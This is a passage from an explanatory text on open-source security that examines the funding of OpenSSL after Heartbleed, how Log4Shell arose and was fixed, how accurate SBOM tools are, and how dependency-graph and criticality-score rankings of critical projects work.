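Latané and Darley also let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those who sat with two accomplices instructed to ignore it. People took others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Users of a popular package may reason the same way when they hear no complaints about it.

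The comparison is weak in other respects. The students heard someone in distress, knew that the others could hear it too, and could help by opening a door. Heartbleed gave no such signal. Many companies did not know they were running OpenSSL, and most could not have found the bug if they had tried. Companies that did not know they had a responsibility were not leaving it to others, and reminding them of it would achieve little unless they also had a list of their packages and someone able to read the code.

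### What changed after the money arrived

Walden compared OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed, using the project's records up to the end of 2019. The method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after it, and measures the jump between them. In April 2014, the estimated number of changes per month jumped from 46 to 169, and the number of people making them from 7 to 21. For the code itself, Walden used February 2015, when the team reformatted everything to a common style and began a large clean-up. The code shrank by about 11%, mainly because the team removed obsolete parts, and became simpler by several measures.

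The counts of vulnerabilities are the most telling result:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before Heartbleed | 64 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already in the public code, some of them for years. Walden concludes that a low count may simply mean that a project makes little effort to look. The records also support this. Developers mentioned fixing bugs reported by Coverity's free scans until January 2009, and then not again until 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed. Around the time of Heartbleed, the project also had almost 1,500 unresolved reports from users and contributors.

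Review also became stricter. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people authorized to accept changes had to approve each one. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version that contained Heartbleed to 152 in version 1.1.1.

None of this isolates the effect of money. Heartbleed brought attention, volunteers, new rules and salaries within a few months, and Walden studied one project without a comparison group. Of the 554 people who contributed after Heartbleed, 331 made a single change, and the initiative was probably not paying them. Only one of the vulnerability reports came from the audit that it did pay for. In May 2014, George Rosamond called the funding argument senseless on a mailing list for BSD users and blamed a lack of direction. Baldwin (2014), in *funding news*, added that specialists tend to write their own part well and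 the surrounding code badly, which is where the Heartbleed bug was.

The effects of money and direction are hard to separate here, though. The initiative supported the team's first in-person meeting in late 2014, where members drafted the style guide, the release plan and the security policy. Four salaried people could then spend months on a clean-up that no customer had ordered. There is good evidence that sustained attention improved OpenSSL, and the salaries probably made that attention possible.

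### Where companies pay without being asked

Plenty of shared code has paid developers without a rescue fund. Two readers who commented on Kamp's article disagreed about why. One said that rival corporations pay for much of the work on Linux because of its licence, the GPL. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, so no competitor can keep those improvements private. The other replied that the Apache Software Foundation's projects do well without such a licence, and that companies contribute when software is central to their business. The second explanation fits OpenSSL better, because almost everyone needed it but hardly anyone sold encryption, and the software seemed to work.

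After Heartbleed, Google made its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, for Android and Chrome. This was sensible for Google, but Google was one of the users with the most to gain from improving OpenSSL, and it now had less reason to work on the version everyone else was using.

The largest users often don't pay, although the theory also predicts that they will. Kamp asked companies to fund work on Varnish, a program that speeds up websites, and all but one of the big corporations that relied on it gave nothing. Smaller firms kept it going. According to Kamp, the head of a small company knows which free software it uses, while in a large one a request for funding never reaches anybody who can approve it. A dozen medium-sized companies each paying $500 a month would provide $72,000 a year, which could make a great difference to one package.

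Larger groups of donors can succeed too. The PHP Foundation (2026) reports that 536 sponsors and individuals supported its work on PHP, a language for building websites, in 2025. It had 11 paid developers at the end of the year and wrote about 42% of the changes to the language's core. Marquess said that OpenSSL's developers worked out of pride in their craft, a motive that none of the models above includes. Pride can keep a project going for years, but it leaves the project dependent on very few people. An attacker later exploited such dependence by pressuring the lone maintainer of xz utils.

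### Who pays now

Governments can pay for public goods out of taxes, and Germany does so through the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024 its main fund had put more than €23.5 million into over 60 technologies, an average of somewhat under €400,000 each (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). Two recent contracts mostly pay for new capabilities. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, is receiving more than €1 million to prepare them for quantum computers (Let's Encrypt, 2026). The operating system FreeBSD is getting €464,160 to improve how it handles large companies' workloads (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). Public money can also be uncertain, and in *Applications Open* the agency warned applicants of delays because the German parliament had not approved a budget for 2025.

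Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme that companies fund jointly, focuses on security. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that over four years its grants have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. In October 2026 Alpha-Omega announced the results of an audit of Mbed-TLS, another encryption library. No customer of OpenSSL was paying for this kind of work in 2014.

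AI companies have become large donors, partly because their own products are generating more bug reports than maintainers can handle. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser hopes to bring AI security tools to hundreds of thousands of projects. The money would come to $125 each if divided among 100,000 projects, so it can either buy tools for many projects or pay people to work on a few. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

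Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes a further commitment by Anthropic of up to $100 million in credits for its models, $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and its partner, the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Credits can help a project find or fix bugs, but maintainers cannot pay rent with them. Apache first said that the $1.5 million would support infrastructure such as build systems, security processes and community services. It then presented the same gift as the start of a $10 million programme for "responsible AI". FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) reported the change within days.

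## Log4Shell, a flaw made of features that worked as documented

Log4j, an Apache Software Foundation project, is a free package that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021 the public learned that anyone who could get a line of text into such a record could often take over the computer running the program. The flaw became known as Log4Shell. Unlike Heartbleed, which came from one missing check in one function, it needed three pieces of software to work together, and Apache had built only one of them.

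### From a log entry to a stranger's code

A logging library writes a running program's events to a file, such as a member signing in, a booking failing or a database query taking nine seconds. Grobmeier (2025), in *The long history of log4j*, describes logging as "the art of making sense of a system". Programs routinely log text from outside, because a failed login is hard to investigate without the name the visitor typed.

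Developers set the layout of each log line with a pattern. In the 2025 FOSDEM talk *What if log4shell were to happen today*, the chair of Apache's logging project explains that a pattern can hold two kinds of placeholder. One begins with a percent sign and stands for something like the date or the message. The other, called a lookup, is an expression that Log4j replaces with a value from elsewhere, such as a computer setting. Log4j filled in the percent placeholders first, including the message, and then expanded any lookups in the result. If a visitor typed a lookup as a name, Log4j therefore expanded it as if the developer had written it. Expanding lookups first would have left the visitor's text unchanged.

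One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets Java programs look things up by name in a directory. For example, a program can look up "the bookings database" and get its address. The lookup could also specify which server to query, and the reply could point to Java code, which Java might then download and run.

Suppose that Courtbook is a Java program that uses Log4j, and that a stranger tries to sign in under a name that is really a JNDI lookup pointing to the stranger's own server:

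| What happens | Whose feature it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Courtbook logs the name | Courtbook's | investigating failed logins |
| Log4j expands the expression in the name | Log4j's | adding dates, settings and other details to a log |
| the expression queries the stranger's server | Log4j's, using JNDI | finding resources by name |
| Java loads the code named in the reply | Java's | fetching ready-made components from a directory |

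The stranger's code now runs inside Courtbook. The attack needed no password and no mistake by the tennis club's staff. In the video game Minecraft, a chat message could be enough to exploit the flaw. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity in the US government's vulnerability database.

Apache says Log4Shell arose from "intentionally designed features (as opposed to mistakes or bugs)". The chair of the logging project is more critical, and calls the order of expansion a flaw that the project had classified as a feature. The documentation of the logging commands also did not specify whether Log4j interprets logged text. remkop, a Log4j maintainer, explained that it could not, because the answer depends on the configuration. A developer who read only that documentation would not have learned that logging a name could do more than write it down.

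### A request that took a day

The JNDI lookup came from a user. In *Lookup support for JNDI resources?*, a message to Log4j's mailing list on 17 July 2013, Ko (2013) asked for a way to give each web application on a server its own log file. Log4j could use JNDI to identify the running application without any extra code. The maintainer Ralph Goers replied, "This should be easy to do", and invited Ko to send the code. The project accepted it the next day.

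The main history of what followed is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to study major security incidents. The review found that Apache had clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code, and that Ko's contribution went through the standard process. Apache's president, David Nalley, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that an experienced developer known at Apache had requested the feature and that a core member of the project had reviewed it.

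In the formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko asks for JNDI lookups "in the configuration". The people who run a program write its configuration, so a lookup there is about as trustworthy as they are. The request does not mention logged messages, but Log4j also expanded lookups in messages, including the new JNDI ones. A reviewer who compared Ko's code with the request could correctly have concluded that the code did what it was supposed to do.

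The board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have identified the flaw, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. According to the news site LWN, nobody was paid to maintain Log4j. Even with money, the project might not have found a suitable reviewer in 2013. Apache says that few people then knew that JNDI could become dangerous in combination with another package, and the earliest public warning the board lists is from 2015.

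Apache's developers told the board that security testing software would not have caught the flaw, and Nalley told the Senate committee that no tool on the market in early 2022 would have caught it either.

### Warnings that never met

The board lists four times researchers drew attention to JNDI or to related dangers in Java. A talk in January 2015 showed how attackers could run code by getting a Java program to rebuild objects from data they had supplied. In August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh demonstrated at Black Hat, a large security conference, how an attacker could run code through JNDI lookups. Further research followed in 2017 and 2019. Apache says that the Black Hat presentation recommended against doing exactly what Log4j was doing, and that the advice never reached Log4j's maintainers.

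A user had given the maintainers a different warning. According to the chair's talk, the expansion of logged messages came to the project's attention in 2014. The chair probably meant a complaint in the project's public tracker, the Apache Software Foundation's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*. The user worked with Camel, another Apache package, whose expressions have the same form as Log4j's. When Camel logged one, Log4j tried to fill in a date and reported an error. The user objected that nobody knew which strings Log4j would interpret, and asked for a way to disable lookups, suggesting that they should probably be off by default.

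That was very close to the eventual remedy. But the complaint was about a harmless date, and the project treated it as a compatibility problem between packages. It let users turn the expansion off but left it on by default, because somebody might be relying on it.

By August 2016, all the facts needed to find the flaw were public. The Camel user knew that Log4j expanded logged text, Ko and Goers knew that one kind of expression queried JNDI, and Muñoz and Mirosh knew what JNDI could be made to load, but none of them had all three facts. Many more Camel users would hardly have helped, though one person who had read both the complaint and the Black Hat slides might have found the flaw.

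The important discovery about JNDI came in 2016, but nobody who knew the danger connected it with Log4j for another five years. This was probably largely because projects review code when it changes. The lookup had been in Log4j since 2013, and nobody had a particular reason to reread a finished feature. Grobmeier, in *Teaching Logging*, calls it "a feature we added, forgot". The chair thinks hardly anyone by 2016 remembered that JNDI could fetch code from a directory and run it. Nalley pointed out that some of the systems involved dated from the 1990s, when security was a very different matter.

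The security researchers had the opposite problem, because they knew what to look for but not where. Google's figures for 2021 imply that Maven Central, the main registry for Java, held more than 400,000 packages. Many programs use JNDI for ordinary purposes, and it is dangerous only when text from outside reaches it. A logging library is an odd place to look for that, because most people think of logging as writing things down. This makes the long delay less surprising, though it doesn't prove why any particular researcher missed the flaw.

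### Sixteen days from report to release

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, e-mailed Apache a description of the flaw, a pointer to the code and a working demonstration. Apache says the finder discovered it by reading the code. Raymond's argument partly holds, since an outsider with the right knowledge could inspect Log4j and did, though finding the flaw took more than eight years.

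Apache then had to fix the flaw without revealing it, and its openness made that difficult. The maintainers discussed the first changes in public on 29 and 30 November, and a patch was visible for nine days before users had an official version to install. The report had arrived the day before Thanksgiving, when several maintainers in the United States were with their families. Only two people knew how to make a release, and the project customarily held release votes open for 72 hours.

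On 9 December the Alibaba engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. A security company, BoundaryX, had posted a partly obscured picture of an attack. Because the post analysed Apache's test release of 7 December, the board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX or someone connected with it had worked out the flaw from the fix, though it could not confirm this. Apache released version 2.15.0 earlier than planned, on 10 December. Public code had helped one person find the flaw and may well have helped another expose it before users could protect themselves. The board now advises projects to assume that a visible security fix discloses the flaw, and to publish a warning at the same time as the fix.

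Version 2.15.0 turned off lookups in messages by default. The project had kept the feature on for years for the sake of users who might rely on it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Message lookups should be disabled by default* gives the maintainers' reasons for the change and reports that searches of GitHub and of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, had found no use of the feature. Version 2.16.0 removed it a few days later, as Goers records in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*.

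As with OpenSSL, the attention led to more reports. Researchers found three more vulnerabilities in Log4j 2 before the end of December, and companies that had just installed one new version had to install another. The chair says that the project has since dropped features nobody used and moved others into separate packages, so that a program without a feature cannot be affected by its flaws. If Log4Shell happened again, the maintainers would first delete the dangerous feature and restore it only if someone found a better solution.

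Alibaba's engineer may have hurt the company by reporting the flaw. Several news outlets wrote that China's technology ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company had not told the ministry soon enough. The board could not verify the reason, but it worried that such penalties would discourage other researchers from going to the maintainers first.

### Looking for Log4j

Once a fix existed, somebody had to install it wherever Log4j was running, but Apache could not tell anyone where that was. Users download its packages without signing a contract or leaving an address. When a senator asked Nalley how many products contained Log4j, he said the number was "unknowable by me". Many users did not know either. Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, took calls from people who wanted help but could not say whether they had Log4j, and some did not know what it was.

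On 16 December 2021, Google counted 35,863 packages in Maven Central with at least one affected version, more than 8% of the registry. The count included packages that used either of two parts of Log4j: log4j-api, which supplies the commands that other programs call, and log4j-core, which carries them out. The official description of the flaw had listed both. After a correction established that only log4j-core was affected, Google's count fell to just over 17,000, or about 4%. That is still twice the average for a security warning about Maven packages, and the median warning affects less than 0.1%. Neither count includes programs distributed outside Maven Central.

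Google's breakdown of how packages came to include Log4j covers only the larger count of 35,863. About 7,000 of those packages, or a fifth, depended on it directly. The rest included it through other packages, as a transitive dependency. Log4j was more than one level down in over 80% of the packages, most often five levels and in a few cases nine.

The depth makes repairs slow. In Courtbook, the arithmetic package bignum is three levels down, below mailpost and lockbox. If bignum's maintainers fixed a flaw, lockbox's maintainers would normally have to publish a version that requires the new bignum, and mailpost's maintainers would then have to adopt the new lockbox. Only then could Courtbook's developer get the fix by updating mailpost. With five levels, one inactive project anywhere in the chain can delay the fix for every project above it.

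Java's conventions add to the delay because Java packages usually name an exact version of each dependency. Packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, often accept a range, so the next build picks up a fix automatically, though Google notes that ranges can let in new problems just as quickly. Java's installation tool uses the first version it finds as it works down from the program, so Courtbook's developer could override the old bignum by listing the repaired one directly, but only if they knew that bignum was there.

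Within a week, maintainers had fixed 4,620 of the packages in the first count, about 13%. Google thought this was fast. For earlier critical flaws in Maven packages, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever received a fix.

Large companies with good records of their software coped best. Cisco's security chief, Brad Arkin, told the Senate committee that the company knew within about 72 hours which products needed changes, and had patches within two weeks for the products that customers run themselves. After Heartbleed, identifying the affected products had taken 50 days. But some copies of Log4j were inside components from Cisco's suppliers, and engineers had to work out whether each product ever ran that code.

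Others had a much harder time. One US cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people. To deal with Log4j, organisations put off other work, including fixing other vulnerabilities. Software bills of materials, which list a program's components, should have made the search easier, but none of the users the board consulted had found Log4j with one.

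### Fewer attacks than people feared

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw at once. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second. Many of the early attempts came from researchers and security companies looking for vulnerable machines, and defenders often could not tell them from criminals.

The board was nevertheless somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted. As of July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. Jen Miller-Osborn of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the Senate committee that her team had mostly seen attackers using other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, along with some ransomware. She credited the quick response with preventing anything worse.

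That may be right, but the evidence is limited. Nobody kept a central record of break-ins through Log4j, most victims had no duty to report them, and many organisations collected no data on them. A spy who used the flaw once and left quietly would probably not appear in the board's findings. The same uncertainty applies to the years before 2021. The earliest known use was on 1 December, a week after Alibaba's report, and looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. Nalley said Apache had no sign of anything earlier, but admitted that this was not great evidence.

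The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, and so far it looks right. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, tracks how many Log4j downloads are of versions that still have the flaw:

| Period | Vulnerable share of Log4j downloads |
|---|---|
| mid-January 2022 | about 30% |
| July 2024 | about 10% |
| 2025 | about 13% |

The last figure comes from Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* and represents about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. That is about 4,600 an hour, compared with the 10,000 an hour that Nalley reported for January 2022. The share had been falling but has shown no clear decline since 2024. It ranges from 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*.

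Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated builds may download the same old version repeatedly, which inflates the count, while many big companies download it only once and keep a local copy. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a more direct measurement by Contrast Security, whose software monitors programs as they run. In late 2024, 12% of the Java applications Contrast observed still used a vulnerable version. Those applications belong to organisations that monitor their software, so the share elsewhere could be higher.

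Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports that Sonatype calls this "corrosive risk", meaning that a fix exists but users do not adopt it. At the FOSDEM talk, someone asked the chair what could be done about people who stay on old versions. The chair replied that part of the industry had downloaded every new release within the first month. For the rest, the chair said the answer was perhaps the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and fines, but added, "I don't know".

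## Software bills of materials and criticality scores as maps of the whole

Many organisations struggled to find Log4j in December 2021 because they had no reliable list of what their software contained. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to be that list, in machine-readable form. Researchers have also mapped the dependencies of entire registries, and funders have ranked open-source projects to decide which ones need help.

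### Courtbook's list of components

Suppose that Courtbook's developer wrote it in JavaScript. The part of its SBOM that deals with e-mail might contain this:

| Component | Version | Identifier | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| courtbook | 1.0.0 | pkg:npm/courtbook@1.0.0 | mailpost |
| mailpost | 3.2.0 | pkg:npm/mailpost@3.2.0 | lockbox, textfill |
| lockbox | 1.4.1 | pkg:npm/lockbox@1.4.1 | bignum |
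| textfill | 2.0.5 | pkg:npm/textfill@2.0.5 | none |
| bignum | 0.9.3 | pkg:npm/bignum@0.9.3 | none |

The full file would also cover pageserver and tablestore, and would record who made the list, when and with which tool. Each component's identifier combines its registry, name and version, so a program can look it up in a database of known vulnerabilities. If somebody announces a flaw in bignum 0.9.3, the program finds the match and follows the last column back through lockbox and mailpost to Courtbook.

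SBOMs come in two main formats. SPDX grew out of work at the Linux Foundation on tracking software licences, and CycloneDX grew out of work at OWASP, a software security non-profit, on finding vulnerable components. Either can hold the table above. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) points out that both formats specify in detail how to describe a component but do not define precisely which components to list.

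An SBOM's contents also depend on when it is made. A source SBOM comes from the files in which developers declare their dependencies. It is easy to make and, according to *sbom-unifier* (2026), widely used, but it may include packages that never reach the user. A build SBOM records what the build tools fetched and combined. A customer who has only the finished file must infer its components from traces in the file, and may miss some. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed that every SBOM state whether it was made before, during or after the build.

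### Three tools and three different lists

Prado and colleagues ran three common SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, all popular on GitHub. They compared the results with lockfiles, in which an installation tool records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. On average, the tools found these shares of the packages in a project's lockfiles:

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
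|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low JavaScript figures mostly reflect a disagreement about what to count. Syft and Trivy often leave out packages that developers need only for writing or testing a program. Syft does so inconsistently. In one project that used npm's own installer, it listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. In projects that used two other installers, Yarn and pnpm, it listed both kinds. Trivy omits development packages by default, but because of a bug it still lists some of their dependencies.

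Leaving out development packages makes sense for a customer who wants to know what is running. Prado and colleagues count them because attackers have targeted these packages too. They suggest that an SBOM should list every component and label its purpose, so that readers can filter the list themselves.

Other gaps are harder to defend. The tool cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that a program has no dependencies, and cdxgen found only 3.2% of the Rust packages. The tools also disagreed about package names. One project used @hot-loader/react-dom under the alias react-dom, the name of a different, very popular package. Syft reported the real name, but cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias, so a search for known vulnerabilities based on their lists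 would have checked the wrong package.

Other comparisons found similar disagreement. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a test in which nine scanners found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools on Python projects with known contents and found them moderately accurate at identifying packages but poor at identifying their suppliers and licences. Differences between tools can also help an attacker. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes attacks that confuse the programs reading a project's files, which could change what an SBOM contains.

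### What the law requires

In the United States, Executive Order 14028 of 2021 set out to improve the security of the software that federal agencies buy. That year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration set the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM): each component's supplier, name, version and identifier; the dependencies between components; and the SBOM's author and date. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier field.

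A separate rule required agencies to collect a form in which software producers vouched for their own development practices before the agencies could use certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The White House budget office dropped the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director criticised the old policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and for ignoring insecure hardware (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026).

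Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form, and may require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. An agency that doesn't request SBOMs may know every product it runs but not which ones contain Log4j.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for software products on the EU market from December 2027, when most of its other duties also take effect. Manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts earlier, in September 2026. Prado and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could break the SBOM rule without noticing because of the tool it chose.

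### Mapping a whole registry

An SBOM covers one program, but a registry's public records are enough to map every package in the registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) maps npm as of April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. The map has an arrow from each package to every package it directly depends on. A package's implicitly trusted packages are all those that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Its implicitly trusted maintainers are everyone who can publish a new version of at least one of those packages. Its reach is the set of all packages that depend on it directly or indirectly, which can be found by following the arrows backwards.

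Courtbook implicitly trusts eight packages. If each has two maintainers and nobody maintains more than one, Courtbook also trusts 16 people. Relying on an npm package requires trust because it can run scripts on the user's computer during installation, and afterwards it has all the privileges of the program that includes it. The package bignum has a reach of three because lockbox, mailpost and Courtbook all rely on it.

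The average npm package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. By then, installing it meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected more than 134,000 others, and 20 maintainers together could affect over half of the registry.

These averages are rough. Whenever one package relies on another, that adds one to the first package's count of trusted packages and one to the second package's reach, so the two averages must be equal, as Zimmermann and colleagues note. Yet they report an average of about 80 trusted packages and an average reach of about 230, presumably because they averaged over different sets of packages.

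He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, give newer figures, from September 2023. They sampled 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm but are not npm packages themselves. The table leaves out development packages:

| | Median direct dependencies | Median transitive dependencies | Mean transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular npm packages | 3 | 11 | 66 |
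| GitHub projects | 11 | 150 | 392 |

Half of the popular packages have 11 transitive dependencies or fewer, and a minority with very many pull up the mean. The 2018 figure of 79 packages may likewise be a poor guide to a typical package. The GitHub projects are closer to the programs that people run, and they have far more dependencies. With development packages included, their median rises to 848.

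*A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) ran npm's own dependency solver on almost 700,000 packages and found an average of 168 dependencies. This is higher than the average Zimmermann and colleagues found, but they worked from declared dependencies, so the difference does not prove that the typical package's dependencies had doubled.

The problem extends beyond npm. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. Projects from Maven Central, the Java registry, averaged 24.7 transitive dependencies for each direct one, compared with 4.3 for npm and about one for Rust's registry. But Arafat counted development packages for npm and apparently not for Maven, which probably lowers npm's ratio by adding to its direct dependencies. On average, npm and Maven projects had almost the same total number of packages,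 at 84 and 80.

A registry could use such a map to decide what to check first. Zimmermann and colleagues calculate that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the number of unvetted maintainers that an average package has to trust. Vetting 300 packages would likewise halve the number of unvetted packages it has to trust, but someone would have to keep reviewing the updates. If each of the 400 most popular packages published one new release, reviewers would have more than 100,000 changed lines to read in total.

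### A score that falls when a maintainer works alone

Anyone who wants to vet or fund the most important projects first needs a ranking. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group at the Linux Foundation, offers one in the Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*. It rates projects from 0 to 1 on ten signals, such as their age, their number of contributors and how often they publish releases. The programmer Rob Pike devised the formula:

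C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

Here Sᵢ is the value of a signal, αᵢ is its weight, and Tᵢ is the threshold at which the signal contributes its full weight. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 raises the score about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Take only two signals, dependents and contributors. Both have a weight of 2, and their thresholds are 500,000 and 5,000. Suppose that 100,000 projects depend on lockbox, which has one contributor. The first signal is worth log(100,001) / log(500,001) = 0.88, and the second log(2) / log(5,001) = 0.08. The weights are equal, so the score is the average, 0.48. The table compares this with two other cases:

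| Package | Dependents | Contributors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lockbox with a lone maintainer | 100,000 | 1 | 0.48 |
| lockbox with a large team | 100,000 | 100 | 0.71 |
| a less popular package with a large team | 2,000 | 100 | 0.56 |

Having only one maintainer lowers lockbox's score by almost a third and ranks it below a package with one-fiftieth as many dependents. The working group reasons that people contribute to projects that matter, which is often true. But it also wants to use the scores to improve the security of critical projects, and for that purpose a shortage of people should move a project up the list.

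In *Understanding and Applying the OpenSSF Criticality Score in Open Source Projects*, a guest post on OpenSSF's blog, Naveen (2023) concedes that the score mainly measures activity. A project that many others depend on may score low because it has little activity.

The number of dependents is also an estimate. The working group counts mentions of a project in commit messages, because this works even for languages such as C that have no dependency graph. Pfeiffer, in *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor*, objects that this method gives false results for projects whose names are ordinary words, such as "tasks".

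Pfeiffer compared the scores with two other measures. PageRank, originally designed to rank web pages, rates a package by the packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The truck factor is the number of developers a project can lose before it is in danger. Across 92 projects, the criticality score had almost no correlation with PageRank (0.03) and a moderate one with the truck factor (0.54), so projects with more core developers tended to score higher. The sample contained only projects with a high PageRank, which makes a correlation with it harder to detect. Even so, some individual results are odd. For example, the package idna ranked 14th in Python's registry by PageRank and had one core developer, but scored only about 0.48.

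Pfeiffer proposes adding PageRank to the formula, along with an inverted truck factor that would give projects with fewer core developers a higher score. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* displays the criticality score and is meant to cover the 10,000 highest-scoring projects, which will make projects with a single maintainer less likely to be included.

### The census of 2015

An earlier ranking, *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015), gave projects extra points for a lack of contributors. After Heartbleed, the Core Infrastructure Initiative had asked for a list of projects that needed investment, with a focus on those with little activity. Wheeler and Khakimov started with the packages in a basic Debian web server and added others that seemed important. They worked quickly and did not examine the security of the code.

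*Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), a blog post by a developer who built an index of open-source packages, looks back at the results. Projects earned points for past vulnerabilities, for popularity, for being written in C and for handling data from outside. The largest item, worth up to 5 of the 13 available points, was having no contributors in the past year. The results for the three projects whose failures became famous were mixed:

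| Project | Place in the census, July 2015 | When the flaw or attack became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | in the top quarter | 2014 |
| Log4j | not included | 2021 |
| xz utils | 254th of 428 | 2024 |

OpenSSL's place in the census proves little, because Heartbleed had already happened and the census was designed to find similar projects. Log4j was missing because the candidates came mainly from a basic Debian installation. The census also left out sudo and polkit, which control administrator rights on Linux. At the time, sudo had a serious flaw that dated from 2011 and wasn't made public until 2021, and polkit had one that dated from 2009 and wasn't made public until 2022.

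xz utils scored 6. A reviewer had written beside it, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious", and had noticed how few people worked on it. But the data showed five contributors in the past year, so xz got no points for inactivity. According to the blog post, those five were really one exhausted person. The attacker who later joined the project would have counted as another active contributor and made it look healthier.

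OpenSSF's web page for the *Census I Whitepaper* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015) describes xz utils as one of the "riskiest" projects in the census. That description may be based on a second list, whose projects Wheeler and Khakimov selected by hand after looking at the scores.

The top of the ranking was more useful. Libexpat, which reads XML data, came first with all 13 points. It received money from the initiative and now has active maintainers. Libxml2, another XML reader, came 148th with a score of 8 and received none of this money. Its only maintainer stepped down in 2025, after unpaid work on security reports had come to take as much time as a part-time job.

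### Known flaws, unknown flaws and combinations

A good map saves a lot of time once somebody has announced a flaw, as Cisco's quick search for Log4j suggests. A map of a registry also shows which repairs would help most. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Just seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of the cases. Not every case is dangerous, since a program may include a faulty package without ever running the faulty part.

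Even a perfect SBOM cannot flag a vulnerability before a public database lists it. Robinson and colleagues estimate that half of the vulnerabilities reached a public database at least five years and 11 months after the first release that contained them. The real delay is probably longer, because the data include only flaws that have been found. For about 83% of the vulnerabilities, a fix came out before the public notice, so developers who regularly installed new versions could be safe from a flaw before any database listed it.

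Lists of components are weakest on flaws that arise from how the components work together. In 2020, a correct SBOM for a Java program that used Log4j would have included the library and its version number, but nothing about what it did with a visitor's name. Dependencies help narrow the search. One component directly depends on the other in only nine of Courtbook's 36 pairs, so a reviewer could start with those. But the password leak involves Courtbook, mailpost and textfill together. The SBOM lists all three and both dependencies, but not the text that passes between them.

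## The npm registry and how developers choose and vet packages

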